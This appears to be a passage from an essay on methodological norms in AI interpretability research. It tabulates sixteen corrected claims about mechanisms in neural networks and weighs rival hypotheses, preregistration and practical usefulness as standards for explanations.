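Lan and colleagues start from the dispute over permutation networks and propose a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and partial findings that don't fit in a paper. Others could comment at any time, and practices that prove useful would become guidelines. The platform would also link each claim to its evidence and assumptions, and warn readers if any of these turned out to be false. Such a system would be easier to run if papers stated their assumptions, as Lin and Liu want, because each assumption suggests a rival.

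The field's history gives this norm some support, since nearly every correction in the table below came from a different team than the original claim. Outsiders lack what Chamberlin called parental affection for the theory, and they often bring another method. They can also be slow, because checking someone else's experiment takes time and brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewer profiles and credit for partial contributions will help, but the platform has no users yet, so nobody knows whether it would work. They also warn that a study that passes a checklist can seem more rigorous than it is.

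Audits should be as open as the papers they assess. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them, and checked 43 of those claims against the original papers. It doesn't publish the full list of papers, and the annotations will be available only on request after a review period, so outsiders can't repeat the audit until then.

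### Sixteen corrected claims

The table applies these norms to claims from the earlier sections. A test counts as feasible if the researchers could have run it with the methods available when they made the claim. The last column gives the norm most likely to have prompted the test, which is a matter of judgement. "False-case control" means running the test on a case where the claim is false.

| Claim | Year | Correcting rival | Year corrected | Deciding test | Feasible then? | Norm |
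|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation shows what a classifier has learned | By 2018 | The map largely traces edges | 2018 | Randomise the weights | Yes | Null baseline |
| Attention weights give the reason for a prediction | By 2019 | Many sets of weights give the same prediction | 2019 | Replace the weights or make them equal | Yes | Null baseline |
| A few neurons in BERT express each fact | 2021 | Such neurons track words that occur together | 2024 | Run the same search on a grammatical rule | Yes | False-case control |
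| Causal tracing shows which layer to edit | 2022 | Edits also work where tracing finds nothing | 2023 | Compare tracing and editing fact by fact | Yes | Threshold fixed in advance |
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models | 2022 | Function-vector heads matter more for few-shot learning | 2025 | Ablate one type while protecting the other | Partly, as function-vector heads were unknown | Control for correlated components |
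| Othello-GPT's code for the board is essentially nonlinear | 2022 | It encodes "mine" and "yours" linearly | 2023 | Relabel the squares and train a linear probe | Yes, given the labels | **None: new labelling** |
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model knows | 2022 | It finds whichever difference stands out | 2023 | Insert random words and opinions | Yes | False-case control |
| A circuit of 26 heads explains how GPT-2 small chooses a name | 2022 | The choice also depends on the object | 2026 | Score the model's errors separately | Yes | Reporting across settings |
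| Attention does the multiplying in "Clock" networks | 2023 | ReLU does most of it | 2025 | Examine the numbers that enter ReLU | Yes | Naming the rival |
| Permutation networks multiply matrices | 2023 | Their neurons detect cosets | 2024 | Measure how inputs to neurons vary within cosets | Yes | Naming the rival |
| Interventions show that neurons detect cosets | 2024 | Networks without useful cosets respond in the same way | 2024 | Repeat the interventions on addition modulo 53 | Yes | False-case control |
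| Cosets explain how permutation networks work | 2024 | The networks permute a set of vectors | 2024 | Attempt compact proofs from both accounts | Only with the new account | **None: new mathematics** |
| Readable latents reflect what a network has learned | 2023 | Sparse text can produce them without training | 2025 | Train autoencoders on randomised networks | Yes, and a small version passed | Null baseline |
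| A large enough dictionary reveals the true features | 2023 | The features found depend on dictionary size | 2025 | Move latents between dictionaries | Yes | Reporting across settings |
| "Chat-only" latents are concepts that chat tuning added | 2024 | The L1 penalty creates many of them | 2025 | Check the latents against the base model's activations | Yes | False-case control |
| Networks that multiply modulo a prime don't use a Clock | Before 2026 | They add exponents on a circle | 2026 | Rewrite the numbers as exponents | Yes, given the labels | **None: new labelling** |

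No norm would reliably have caught three of these errors. The deciding probe for Othello-GPT was easy to run, but no rule would have led a researcher to try "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. No rule would have led anyone to rewrite numbers as exponents, either. For the permutation networks, someone had to work out a new mathematical account before it could be compared with the old one. Platt conceded this, writing that devising hypotheses and experiments requires "intellectual inventions".

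Norms can still show that an explanation is incomplete. The old linear Othello probe had a negative score against Garg's baseline. That result would have shown researchers in 2022 that their probe wasn't detecting flips at all, though not what to look for.

The two other entries that credit "naming the rival" are generous, because they assume that the researchers would have thought of the right one. Chughtai's team did not, even though a hint of the cosets was visible in its own plots. Olsson's team named a rival to induction heads, but a different rival prevailed.

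The test behind the entry for chat-only latents, training the crosscoder on two copies of the same model, would have been easy to run. The copies share every concept, so any latent that appears to be exclusive to one is an artefact. The test would probably have revealed some, given how the L1 penalty treats shared concepts.

### Hindsight, exploration and straw rivals

Choosing the right norm for an error is easy once the answer is known. The table also includes only claims that someone corrected, so it can't show how often the same norms would have cast doubt on a correct explanation. The randomisation test, for example, made Guided Backpropagation look worse than it was. A fairer trial would apply the norms to claims that are still open, record the resulting predictions, and check them once the claims are settled.

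Strict norms could also discourage exploration. *Novel predictions arise from contradictions* contrasts clinical trials, which test a fixed hypothesis, with basic research, where scientists typically don't know what to expect before they analyse the data. Much of interpretability is basic research in this sense. For example, Olah's team could hardly have registered a prediction that a neuron would respond to both cat faces and cars.

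A team can register some predictions and still explore. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) labels each analysis as planned or added later, and fixes the quantity and decision rule for each planned analysis before computing the result. Vaccaro's template has researchers make the same division and describe their pilot runs. Failed predictions can also lead to new findings. McCann's main finding, that retrained networks represent much the same features in rotated coordinates, came from asking why the explanation had failed to carry over. The norms matter most when a researcher moves from exploring to claiming that a mechanism exists.

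A requirement to name a rival could produce weak ones, because researchers choose which alternative to test and have a strong incentive to pick one that will lose. Erasure was probably an honest choice of rival in the study of "Sue" and "Tom", but it shows how much stronger the favoured account can look against a distant rival. The definition of the closest rival helps, because a reviewer can ask whether some other account fits the same evidence with fewer changes. It would be better still to let an outsider write the rival before the test, much as Redwood's researchers wanted a critic to extend their hypotheses.

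### Whether usefulness is enough

A more basic objection is that finding the one true explanation may not be worth the effort. Buck Shlegeris and DeepMind's team both moved towards judging methods by their practical results. If a probe catches harmful requests, its users may not care which mechanism it reads. ROME likewise changes what a model writes about the Space Needle whether or not the edited layer stored the fact.

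*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a successful intervention does not necessarily validate an interpretation of how the unmodified model works. Someone who only wants the intervention to work loses nothing by giving up the interpretation.

Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define what "works" means, and that a benchmark may leave out the cases that matter in use. For example, in the experiments on sign errors, subtracting the "minus" direction from Llama-3.3-70B corrected nearly all the held-out minus errors in calculus, so it might have passed a practical evaluation as a repair. But the same dose also flipped all 24 minus signs that the model had got right, because the direction represents the minus sign itself, whether or not it is a mistake. An evaluator who had written down that rival hypothesis would have known to include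 correct answers in the test.

The choice between rivals also matters when conditions change. Lee and colleagues return to their translation model, whose neuron for masculine words might track either profession or gender. Both readings are equally reproducible, but they predict different results on text about female doctors, so a developer needs to know which is right before correcting the model's bias. For practical work, the rivals worth testing are those that, if true, would make the tool fail in its intended use.
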